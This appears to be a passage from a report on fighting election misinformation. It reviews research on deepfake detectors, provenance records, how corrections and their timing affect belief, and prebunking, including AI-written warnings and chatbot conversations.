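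### What a deepfake detector's result means

A deepfake detector is software that scores how likely it is that AI made or altered a file. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

Detectors often fail on fakes from generators that weren't in their training data. In *DF26* (2026), two leading video detectors scored 50% and 63% on a new collection of fakes, down from 94% and 92% on an older one. Copying also makes detection harder. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that ordinary image compression can significantly reduce detectors' performance.

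Retraining makes deepfake detectors more accurate. On a collection of media that had circulated on social networks in 2024, the best commercial detector was 82% accurate and three open-source ones were 61% to 69% accurate. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung raised one of the open-source detectors to 81% by tuning it better, in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025). But retraining a detector to catch fakes from a new tool requires examples of them, and during a short window the forger may be the only person who has any.

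False alarms matter as much as missed fakes. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five tools on 15 genuine news photographs from the Iran war. The tools wrongly called the photographs AI-generated in 13% of the tests, and the worst tool got six of the 15 wrong. With so few photographs, these rates are approximate.

A detector's false alarm can support a lie. After false rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister posted a genuine video of himself in a café. One detector rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Social media users then cited the result as proof that he was dead.

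The chance that a flagged file is fake depends on the share of fakes among the files checked. Suppose a newsroom runs 1,000 clips through a detector in election week, and 20 of them are fake. The detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. It flags 16 fakes and 98 genuine clips, so a flagged clip has only about a 14% chance of being fake.

In general, if a share *b* of files are fake, the detector catches a share *s* of the fakes, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine files, the probability that a flagged file is fake is

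*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same detector gives these results for different shares of fakes:

| Share of all files that are fake | Share of flagged files that are fake | Share of unflagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2% for a flagged clip in the newsroom to have a 90% chance of being fake. A positive result is more informative when a reporter already has other reasons to suspect the clip, because *b* is then higher.

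The detector could still help the newsroom decide what to check first, since only four of the 886 unflagged clips are fake. But somebody has to investigate the 98 false alarms, and the newsroom can no longer rely on unflagged clips being mostly genuine if a new generator defeats the detector. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these problems, since a program that called every clip genuine would be 98% accurate here without catching any fakes. For this reason, *VendorBench-100* (2026) supports reporting error rates for real and fake files separately.

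Running several detectors doesn't necessarily settle whether an image is AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues also tested edited versions of the photographs, and at least one tool's result differed from the others' on 35 of the 45 images. The tools seem to use different standards for what counts as AI-generated. After light retouching that didn't change a photograph's meaning, some flagged 27% of the images and one flagged 93%.

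### What provenance data can prove

Provenance data can show within seconds where a file came from, if the data survive. One form is a signed record, in which a camera or an AI generator attaches details of how it made the file and signs them with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. The other form is a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which is a pattern hidden in the image or sound that a detector can find.

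A valid record of a file's origin doesn't show whether the claim attached to the file is true. A genuine photograph of discarded ballots keeps its valid signature when somebody reposts it with the wrong year. An AI watermark may show only that somebody used AI to sharpen a real picture.

Copying can remove a signed record. A screenshot is a new file without the original's record, and some platforms discard the record when they process an upload. Watermarks inside the image survive some copying, but people can crop out visible ones, as Blachez and colleagues did with images from Gemini. Other files never had a record. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that Meta did not seem to attach signed records to images and videos from its AI generator, although Meta helps lead the industry group behind the main standard.

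Since August 2026, a California law has required large AI companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free public tools for detecting such content. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven of the 13 companies it examined that month had no dedicated public tool. Among the other six, only one company's tool recognised all the test images from its own generator. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots don't check images for provenance data.

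A missing record therefore doesn't prove that an image is genuine or that it is fake. Suppose that half of 100 suspicious images are fake, that 40% of the fakes carry a readable mark, and that none of the genuine images has one. The 80 images without a mark include 30 fakes, so an unmarked image has a 37.5% chance of being fake. A careful forger would also choose a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark before release, so provenance data are likely to expose careless deceivers fastest.

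### Facts that only people or records can supply

These tools can establish where a candidate was on a given evening, or who recorded a phone call, only if somebody has already put the evidence where the tools can find it. Otherwise, a reporter has to ask the people who were there or obtain a diary, a phone record or the original file.

In the invented city, checking the recording took 20 hours, mostly spent waiting for the developer and the original file. Suppose the reporter spent four of those hours transcribing, searching and writing. If AI eliminated that work, the correction delay would fall from 35 hours to 31, a smaller improvement than reaching the developer ten hours sooner.

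AI-written notes depend on the same reporting. R Street found that AI note writers often cited Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and fact-checking sites, so they may have to wait for journalists to cover a new event. Journalists can also establish facts that AI tools miss. AFP's *When AI tries to identify AI* reports that Google's AI search identified a fake picture of Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker, as authentic. AFP's fact-checkers found the person who had created the picture and established that Google's own AI had generated it.

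### Claims that somebody has already checked

The case for AI checking is much stronger when a claim has been checked before, because software only has to recognise the claim and attach the earlier answer, which it can do in seconds. Arora and colleagues found that such claims are common on Bluesky. *Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing some Community Notes by precedent, which could also shorten the wait for human ratings.

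Li and Bakker's results suggest that evidence is often available even when no one has written a correction. Their program skipped only 6.9% of the posts it received for lack of evidence. But it received posts only after enough users had questioned them, so reporting had already had time to appear.

Published fact checks don't always improve a chatbot's answers. Full Fact questioned chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles checking those claims. Grok and one Gemini model used its work to correct their answers about fake images of Earth, but two other Gemini models kept giving incorrect information.

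Matching can also go wrong when a new event resembles an old one. Grok made this mistake with the protest footage when it assigned a new video to a march eight years earlier. A system that attached old corrections automatically could make the same error on thousands of genuine posts.

A forger can avoid a match with earlier checks by making up a new claim. The recording in the invented city would have matched none of them, because nobody had previously accused the candidate of promising away the hospital site.

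## What a correction changes once people see it

People who see a correction usually believe the false claim less, at least for a while. They may still think worse of the person it was about, and that can matter more on polling day than whether they still believe the claim.

### Fact-checks before, during and after a headline

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on when to correct a claim. In two rounds, 2,683 participants read 36 headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each on a scale from 1 to 4. Half of the headlines were true, and the fact-checking site Snopes had identified the other half as fabricated. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, a second saw the tag with the headline, and a third saw it immediately after rating the headline. A control group saw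 no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

Tags shown after the headline reduced misclassification a week later by 25.3%, while tags shown alongside it reduced misclassification by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased misclassification by 6.6% in the first round and reduced it by 5.7% in the second.

The advantage of later tags over simultaneous ones came mainly from the true headlines. For false headlines, average belief after a week was 0.12 points lower than in the control group when the tag came afterwards and 0.08 points lower when it came alongside, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the 25.3% suggests that debunking a lie afterwards works better than labelling it when it appears. It is stronger evidence against tagging headlines beforehand, which did not significantly reduce belief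 in false ones.

Brashier and colleagues conclude that people remember both a false headline and its correction, but that the correction then fades. If falsehoods persisted because people refuse to change their minds, tags shown before the headline should have worked best, since those readers had nothing to unlearn. A tag shown after a reader has judged the headline may be easier to remember because it works like a teacher's feedback on an answer. But the results might differ for people who scroll through a feed without judging each headline, as MIT News points out in *To combat false news, correct after reading*.

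The order may also matter less for other kinds of correction. *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* (2021) tested corrective graphics that participants saw before or after a false post. In a survey of 1,110 of them a week later, the order made no significant difference.

### Corrections that arrive days later

The correction came seconds after the false claim in Brashier and colleagues' experiment, but 35 hours after it in the invented city. Brashier and colleagues did not test a longer gap, but they suggest it might even help, because delayed feedback sometimes improves learning.

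In *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, Rich and Zaragoza (2020) had participants read news reports containing a mistake and gave them the correction either minutes or two days later. They found no evidence that the delay made the correction less effective.

Other results, however, favor early correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies and found that corrections worked less well when time had passed since the false claim. A conference poster by Stevens, Gonzalez and Sitzman (2021), *Health Misconceptions Are More Likely to be Corrected If Refuted Immediately*, reports that people who answered a true-or-false question wrongly were more likely to correct the misconception if it was refuted right away.

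A two-day delay probably weakens a correction only modestly, if at all, because Rich and Zaragoza would have been more likely to detect a larger effect. If so, most of the harm from a slow correction in the invented city would come from people voting before the article reached them, and less from their beliefs becoming harder to correct during the delay.

### Why people keep using a claim they know is false

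The standard demonstration of continued influence uses a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that somebody had carelessly stored flammable liquids there, and later that the liquids had not caused the fire. When asked what could have caused the explosions, they still tended to mention the liquids. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this can happen even when people demonstrably remember the correction.

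One explanation is that the correction leaves the event unexplained. The warehouse still burned down, and the flammable liquids are the only cause anyone has offered. This may be why, as *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* notes, corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. A wholly invented event is easier to correct because nothing is left to explain. If ballots really have gone missing, people may keep the false explanation until somebody finds the true one, and that may take longer than the time available for correction.

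On average, a falsehood has only a small influence on people after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky estimated a correlation of 0.05 between exposure to a corrected falsehood and people's later answers, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) across 6,527 participants.

### How long a correction lasts

Belief in a corrected claim tends to rise again over time. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) compared groups who saw false claims with or without a fact-check. In an immediate test, average belief was 3.88 without the fact-check and 1.92 with it. In a delayed test, the averages were 5.06 and 3.82. The fact-check therefore lowered belief by 1.96 points at first and by 1.24 points later, about 63% of the initial effect.

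In the same experiment's delayed test, people who had seen only the fact-check believed the claim no more than people who had never encountered it. This is reassuring about people who first hear of a claim from its correction, as 4,000 newspaper readers did in the invented city.

Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) followed beliefs for longer in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*. Participants rated headlines before a correction, immediately afterwards, and again after a week or a month. Belief in the corrected headlines rose between the last two ratings, but after a month it was still lower than belief in uncorrected false headlines. Corrections that repeated the false detail and then gave the true one lasted best.

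Wahlheim and colleagues link lasting change to remembering that a correction was made. But forgetting can't fully explain why belief in a mistake returns, because Rich and Zaragoza's participants still remembered the correction when their belief began to recover within two days.

Studies differ on how quickly the effects of corrections fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2025), with 6,983 participants in two experiments, found that the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks but that reminders made them last longer. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which the effects were still detectable after two weeks, and one on COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada in which they had gone within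 weeks.

The fading of a correction's effect hardly matters for a very late release, because somebody who reads the newspaper's article on Saturday night votes the next morning. It matters more for a claim like the one about James Talarico. If a Texan read the former student's denial on 23 October and voted on 3 November, its effect had 11 days to weaken. In such cases, a newsroom could usefully repeat an old correction just before the vote.

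### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A convincing video may be harder to disregard than a headline. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting he took a bribe. They also filmed an actor giving the confession without a face swap, to serve as the genuine video. Before watching, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and the rest saw no warning.

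This table shows the share of participants in the second experiment who judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake confession | Genuine confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General reminder | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The share was 10.4% in a control group that watched a version with the incriminating words drowned out by noise. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the individual percentages are rough.

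Some participants may have disbelieved the warning, but across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of the warned participants who said the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty. Suppose the same were true in the invented city, where 4,000 people saw the correction and believed it. Subtracting the 10% to 12% who blamed Carter without hearing the confession leaves roughly 1,400 to 1,700 people who would still think the candidate had promised away the hospital site because of a recording they knew was fake.

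That is probably too many, because participants knew almost nothing else about Carter, while voters know something about a candidate. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that people may have treated the video as part of a fictional story, much as a film audience accepts that a character is a murderer. The warning came before the video and the questions immediately after it, so the experiments don't show what a correction does a day later.

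*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness named a fictional politician as the driver. A warning made viewers less likely to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more than people who had not seen the video did.

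In the second experiment, a voice-over also introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. As in the Talarico videos, the false evidence was an accusation rather than a confession. The fraud convictions and the deepfake warning together reduced the video's effect by only about half, compared with the doctor and no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the video kept some of its effect because participants had no other suspect for the accident, so rejecting the accusation would have left the case unsolved.

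### A corrected belief and an unchanged opinion

A voter may accept that a candidate never said something and still like her less for it. The best recent evidence comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues. Petrova (2026) writes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in three surveys over a week in 2021. Some watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters or of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants.

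Most viewers doubted the videos, but their opinion of the politicians fell anyway. A point-by-point fact-check immediately afterwards made viewers believe the videos less but did not restore their opinion of the politicians. The fall was largest among people who had supported the politician beforehand, because opponents already had a low opinion.

By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded even without the fact-check. A candidate attacked two weeks before a vote may therefore recover in time, but one attacked two days before may not, even if every voter sees a correction. This gives a deceiver another reason to wait, besides the fact that the effects of ordinary campaign advertisements fade.

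The fakes were crude, with voice actors and visual glitches, and they showed politicians saying things wildly out of character. The study measured opinions rather than votes. A supporter who thinks slightly less of Pelosi may still vote for her party, so the effect on votes is probably smaller than the effect on ratings. There could still be some effect, because a disappointed supporter can also decide not to vote.

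*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) comes closer to measuring votes. In an experiment with 443 people, homemade deepfakes of invented scandals reduced the share who said they would vote for the politician by up to 20% in some cases, though the videos were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories after a debriefing. This result is more encouraging than those of the other deepfake studies, but a debriefing comes from the people who made the fake and can say so with certainty, whereas a newspaper publishing a correction rarely has a confession from the forger.

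Spearing and colleagues note that corrections often eliminate the effect of false statements on people's impressions of a person. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) tested this with a list of statements about a man called John, including a retracted claim that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and found mixed evidence that the claim still influenced people after it was retracted. An accusation about one concrete incident, shown in a vivid video, may be harder to correct than a line in a list.

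### Corrections by chatbot

A chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for believing a claim, which a newspaper article can't. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot countered those reasons. Rani, Danry and colleagues describe the result as a large and durable reduction in belief, of about a fifth (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2026). In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting factual evidence, which is scarce when a claim is only hours old.

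Later experiments found smaller or shorter-lived benefits. Jaidka and colleagues showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore genuine photographs with false captions. Some then had a five-step conversation with a chatbot that asked them to compare the picture, the caption and the evidence before it gave a verdict. Others got a written explanation, a set of links or no correction.

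The chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement in telling true from false, a tiny 0.097 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would outscore one from the control group about 53% of the time. All three corrections made people slightly less willing to share false claims. A week later, none of the groups kept an advantage, and the chatbot group had lost ground relative to the control group, most sharply in India and Singapore.

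Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items with and without an AI's help. Accuracy was 21% higher with the AI, but by the fourth week people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. Because all 67 used the AI, the study can't show how much of the decline the AI caused. The decline fits with an experiment that Jaidka and colleagues cite. In it, 894 people in the United States and India received political information either from a chatbot or as a list, and the chatbot's users felt more confident but were worse at spotting misinformation.

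Lasting skill at spotting fakes is not essential for a single deadline. A voter who asks a chatbot about a recording on Saturday and votes on Sunday needs only a correct answer. The skill matters when the forger posts a second recording on Saturday night and the chatbot has no information about it yet.

### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

Warnings that weaken a fake can also weaken real evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning that the genuine confession was a deepfake cut the share of participants who judged Carter guilty because of the confession from 89.7% to 65.8%. In their third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, the false warning made no significant difference.

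Even the general reminder made participants less sure of Carter's guilt after they watched the genuine video, although it didn't make them significantly more likely to call that video fake. A guilty politician could therefore benefit from public talk about deepfakes without persuading anyone that a particular recording is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings for this reason. But their label seemed to come from a platform, and voters may give less weight to what the accused politician says.

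People have already rejected real footage in this way. The American Prospect quotes Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, which works on authenticating digital records, on genuine videos that people dismissed as fake. The videos showed Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers days before a fatal encounter with them in Minneapolis. Some people who reject real footage may sincerely believe it is fake, as many who doubted the video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café probably did. The liar's dividend is the benefit someone gets from such doubt, whether or not the doubters are sincere.

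A bare denial should not change anyone's mind if guilty and innocent politicians are equally likely to make one. Suppose one scandalous recording in ten is fake and every politician featured in such a recording says "it's AI". Voters who hear the denial should still think there is a 10% chance that the recording is fake. If half of such recordings were fake, they should think the chance is 50%, even when the politician is guilty. A lying politician therefore benefits when a larger share of recordings are fake, or when voters believe so, and doesn't have to make any of the fakes.

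Falsely calling a genuine recording fake is more useful when an election is close, because the liar only has to keep voters unsure until the polls close. Confirming that the recording is genuine takes the same steps as exposing a fake. Someone has to notice it, check it and get the result to voters, so the confirmation can also arrive too late.

An innocent candidate can make her denial more informative by including something a reporter can check quickly, such as where she was that evening or the public speech the forger used to copy her voice. A guilty candidate can invent such details, but she risks being exposed before the vote.

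## Warning people before the false claim arrives

Prebunking warns people before a false claim is released, so it doesn't depend on how long a correction takes. A warning on Thursday can help someone who hears a fake on Saturday night and votes on Sunday morning. It can also help someone who casts an early ballot before any journalist has heard of the fake. But people have to remember the warning when the claim appears.

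Besides warning about a technique or a particular claim, an election office can publish facts that make many false claims less believable. In the invented city, for example, it could have published the fact that any sale of city land requires council votes and public notices.

Psychologists often call such warnings "inoculation", by analogy with vaccines. In a typical inoculation, people receive a warning that somebody may try to mislead them, a weakened example of the misleading argument and an explanation of what is wrong with it.

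### Teaching a technique

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made 90-second videos about five techniques: emotional manipulation, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, about half of which used the technique.

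The videos improved people's ability to recognise a technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the most effective video would outscore someone from the control group about 68% of the time. The gains were smaller for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and for choosing what to share (0.10 to 0.22).

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one of them. Within a day, some of the viewers and a similar group who hadn't seen the video got a one-question quiz on which technique a headline used. Viewers did better, but by slightly less than the minimum difference the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. If half of the control group answered correctly, the difference amounts to four or five more correct answers per 100 people.

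Videos from a larger campaign had similarly small effects. Before the 2024 European elections, Google and its partners showed videos about scapegoating, missing context and personal attacks to more than 120 million YouTube users. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) later tested these videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. It found gains of roughly 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations, and the 50-second versions worked more consistently than the 20-second ones.

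Learning to recognise a manipulation technique does not necessarily help people recognise false claims. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which a lesson about emotional manipulation helped people identify it. The lesson helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. People may also fail to use such a lesson when nobody is quizzing them. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in a social media feed and describe the lesson's effectiveness as limited.

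A broader lesson about persuasion strategies may help most with new claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used 214,646 fact-checked claims to identify the most common persuasion strategies in false claims and how they are combined. They taught the results to some of 749 American adults and reminded them that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. All the participants then rated true claims and AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale.

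The lesson widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. On topics that participants found unfamiliar, it widened the gap by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. This is encouraging, because a late fake is usually unfamiliar. But the effect on unfamiliar topics could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.80 points.

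A forged recording may not use any of these techniques. In the invented city's recording, the candidate calmly promises a developer a piece of land, so a voter trained to notice angry language or scapegoating would find nothing suspicious. Teaching people to spot manipulation techniques is therefore better suited to misleading posts than to fabricated evidence.

### Giving people the facts in advance

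*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on the effects of giving people facts about election security. The first involved 3,772 Americans in the three weeks before the 2022 midterms. One group read a warning about false rumours and four short articles about safeguards, such as how officials protect ballot drop boxes. A second group read about Republican judges and officials who had accepted Joe Biden's victory in 2020, and a control group read about unrelated subjects.

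Immediately afterwards, 75.4% of those who had read about the safeguards said Biden was the rightful winner, compared with 71.8% of the control group. The Republican sources had about the same effect overall (76.1%) and a larger effect among Republicans. One to two months later, people who had read about the safeguards still gave lower estimates of fraud in 2020, while most effects of the Republican sources were no longer detectable. The evidence that the safeguard information had longer-lasting effects is mixed, however, because its effects on some other answers were also no longer detectable.

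The second experiment took place in Brazil in February 2023, after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. Facts from the electoral authority raised the share of people with confidence in the 2022 result from 56.6% to 63.4%. Statements by Bolsonaro's allies raised it slightly more, to 64.2%, but the facts did better on most other measures.

The third experiment, in the United States, tested whether the facts or the warning caused the effect. This table shows the share of participants who thought false statements about elections were accurate.

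| What participants read | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| Facts with a warning about misleading claims | 12.3% | 24.4% |
| Facts alone | 10.6% | 19.7% |

The warning had no measurable benefit and made the facts less effective among Republicans. Carey and colleagues suggest that it reminded them of fact-checkers, whom most Republicans consider biased. An election office may therefore do better to explain its procedures than to warn that somebody is spreading lies.

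None of the three experiments gave participants the facts and then showed them a new false claim. Most participants had probably heard the rumours about fraud for years, so the results show that facts can weaken existing beliefs, but are less informative about how people would respond to a new fake.

Facts about procedures are useful because they apply to many claims and stay true from one election to the next. By contrast, in another American study from 2022, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2023) found that a message about a single rumour changed only beliefs about that rumour. Somebody who knows what a county's ballot envelopes look like could doubt the fake Bucks County video without any warning about it. But knowing how officials count votes doesn't help people recognise an invented accusation of sexual assault.

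Facts can also prepare people for a real event that deceivers often exploit. In *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 10,000 Americans how much they trusted election results in Arizona. Some first learned that news agencies had taken six days to call the 2022 race for governor, and some watched a 40-second official video explaining why accurate counting takes time.

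Without the video, news of the delay reduced the share of people who trusted the results from 66.7% to 60.2%. Among people who watched the video before learning of the delay, 64.1% trusted the results, so the video made up for about 60% of the loss. The video also raised trust among people who heard nothing about the delay, so it seems to have increased trust in general without making people much less sensitive to the delay.

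### Warnings written by AI

A language model can write a warning about a new rumour in minutes. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested such warnings on 4,293 registered American voters in August 2024. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet official facts about election security and a real article promoting a false election rumour, and asked it to write a short article preparing readers for the rumour. Participants read either this warning or an AI-written article about remote work, then all read the article promoting the rumour.

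Belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a 0–10 scale in the control group and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had read the warning. The groups differed by about half a point, and some of that difference remained a week later. The effect was similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents. The warning also limited the damage to people's confidence in the national vote count, but that benefit was no longer detectable after a week.

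The warning had the largest effect where the false article was most persuasive. An article about very old people on New Jersey's voter rolls raised belief by 1.01 points without a warning and by 0.05 with one. The warning had no effect for a rumour about vote totals changing after election day, but the false article hadn't convinced anyone of that rumour.

Linegar and colleagues conclude that human review of the text made no detectable difference, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because they compared different rumours as well as different ways of writing. They had refined their instructions to the model on one rumour, about voter fraud, and then used them unchanged for the other four.

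The model had also read the false article before it wrote the warning. This is realistic for an old rumour. With a late fake, only the forger has the text or recording until the release, and by then a warning can help only people who haven't yet seen the claim. AI saves hours of writing, but the writer still needs to know which claim to warn about.

An AI conversation about one event might prepare people for false claims about the next. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot conversation within days of the event lowered those beliefs by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

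A second gunman was arrested two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump. Participants who had debated with the chatbot had roughly half the odds of saying that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden. But the planned follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church. Because only one of the two follow-ups found an effect, the evidence is too limited to rely on.

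### Why an explanation can work when a tag doesn't

These results seem to conflict with Brashier and colleagues' finding that a "false" tag immediately before a headline did not significantly reduce belief in it a week later. One difference is that Linegar and colleagues' participants read an argument they could use when they met the rumour, while a tag gives readers only a one-word verdict to remember.

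The experiments also measured different things. Most technique experiments tested whether people could spot manipulation a few minutes after a lesson. It is much easier to improve that skill than to change whether people believe a particular headline a week later.

Tags do better when researchers measure their effect sooner. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) tested 2,430 people in the UK on a simulated social media feed. Both "false" tags and inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation, and inoculation reduced it more. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning before a deepfake confession also did little more than say the video was fake, and it weakened the video's influence immediately afterwards. A tag may therefore help someone who is about to vote, even if most of its effect would fade within a week.

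A general warning can be too vague to help, even right after people hear it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment in which telling people in advance that AI is an unreliable source lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article. A correction afterwards did reduce it, and the warning and correction together worked best, so people who have been warned should still get a correction.

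### How long a warning lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that followed people for about a month, with 11,759 participants in total. The experiments tested an article about the scientific consensus on climate change, a game in which players spread fake news, and a video about emotional manipulation. Some participants got a reminder after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

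| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | — | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The article's effect fell by about half in eight days and then faded more slowly. The results for videos conflict. Maertens and colleagues say that the effect lost statistical significance within two weeks, but their last experiment, with 2,220 people, still found an effect after 29 days. The formats also had different subjects and tests, so the table doesn't show that articles are better than videos.

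How well people remembered the lesson best predicted how long it worked. A second video that explained the technique again kept the effect at full strength, while one that only repeated the dangers of misinformation made little difference. A reminder before a vote should therefore repeat the content of the original warning.

### The American warnings of early 2022

In January and February 2022, with Russian troops massed around Ukraine, the US government repeatedly released intelligence about pretexts Russia might stage for an invasion. On 14 January, officials said Russia had sent operatives to carry out an attack it could blame on Ukraine. On 3 February, they described a planned propaganda video with corpses and actors playing mourners. Two weeks later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken listed further possibilities at the UN Security Council, including an invented mass grave and a staged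 drone strike.

On 18 February, the leaders of two Russian-backed regions of Ukraine announced an emergency evacuation, saying that a Ukrainian attack was imminent. Journalists soon found from data in the video files that the leaders had recorded their announcements two days earlier. Russia invaded on 24 February.

The warnings did not prevent the invasion. The video with the mourners never appeared, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the disclosure stopped it, Russia chose another pretext, or the plan was never firm. Western governments and newspapers were suspicious of the pretexts, but they might have been suspicious without the warnings, because satellite photographs showed the troops and Russia had denied sending soldiers to Crimea in 2014 before admitting it. There is no comparable crisis without warnings to measure against.

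The disclosures probably helped fact-checkers more clearly than they helped the public. Reporters who already expected staged incidents knew what to look for, which shortens the time needed to notice a false claim and check it. In Russia, where state television presented the invasion as a response to Ukrainian aggression, the warnings were much less likely to be heard or believed.

The case also shows the risks of a specific warning. The US government would not publish its evidence, partly because that could have exposed its sources, and a reporter at the State Department openly challenged officials to prove the claim about the video. People remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. If Russia hadn't invaded, these warnings might have made people less likely to believe later ones.

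An election office rarely has intelligence this good, and a forger who reads its warning can switch to another claim. The office can rely less on guessing if it describes a group of related claims, as Blinken did. False claims about closed polling places, destroyed ballots and last-minute candidate withdrawals recur often enough to prepare for. A warning that forces a forger to change plans in the last few days before a vote may also help, because a new fake takes time to prepare and spread.

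### Doubt about true news

A warning does harm if it makes people doubt everything. The evidence on this is mostly reassuring. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them generally distrustful. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, average belief in true claims was almost the same with and without the lesson.

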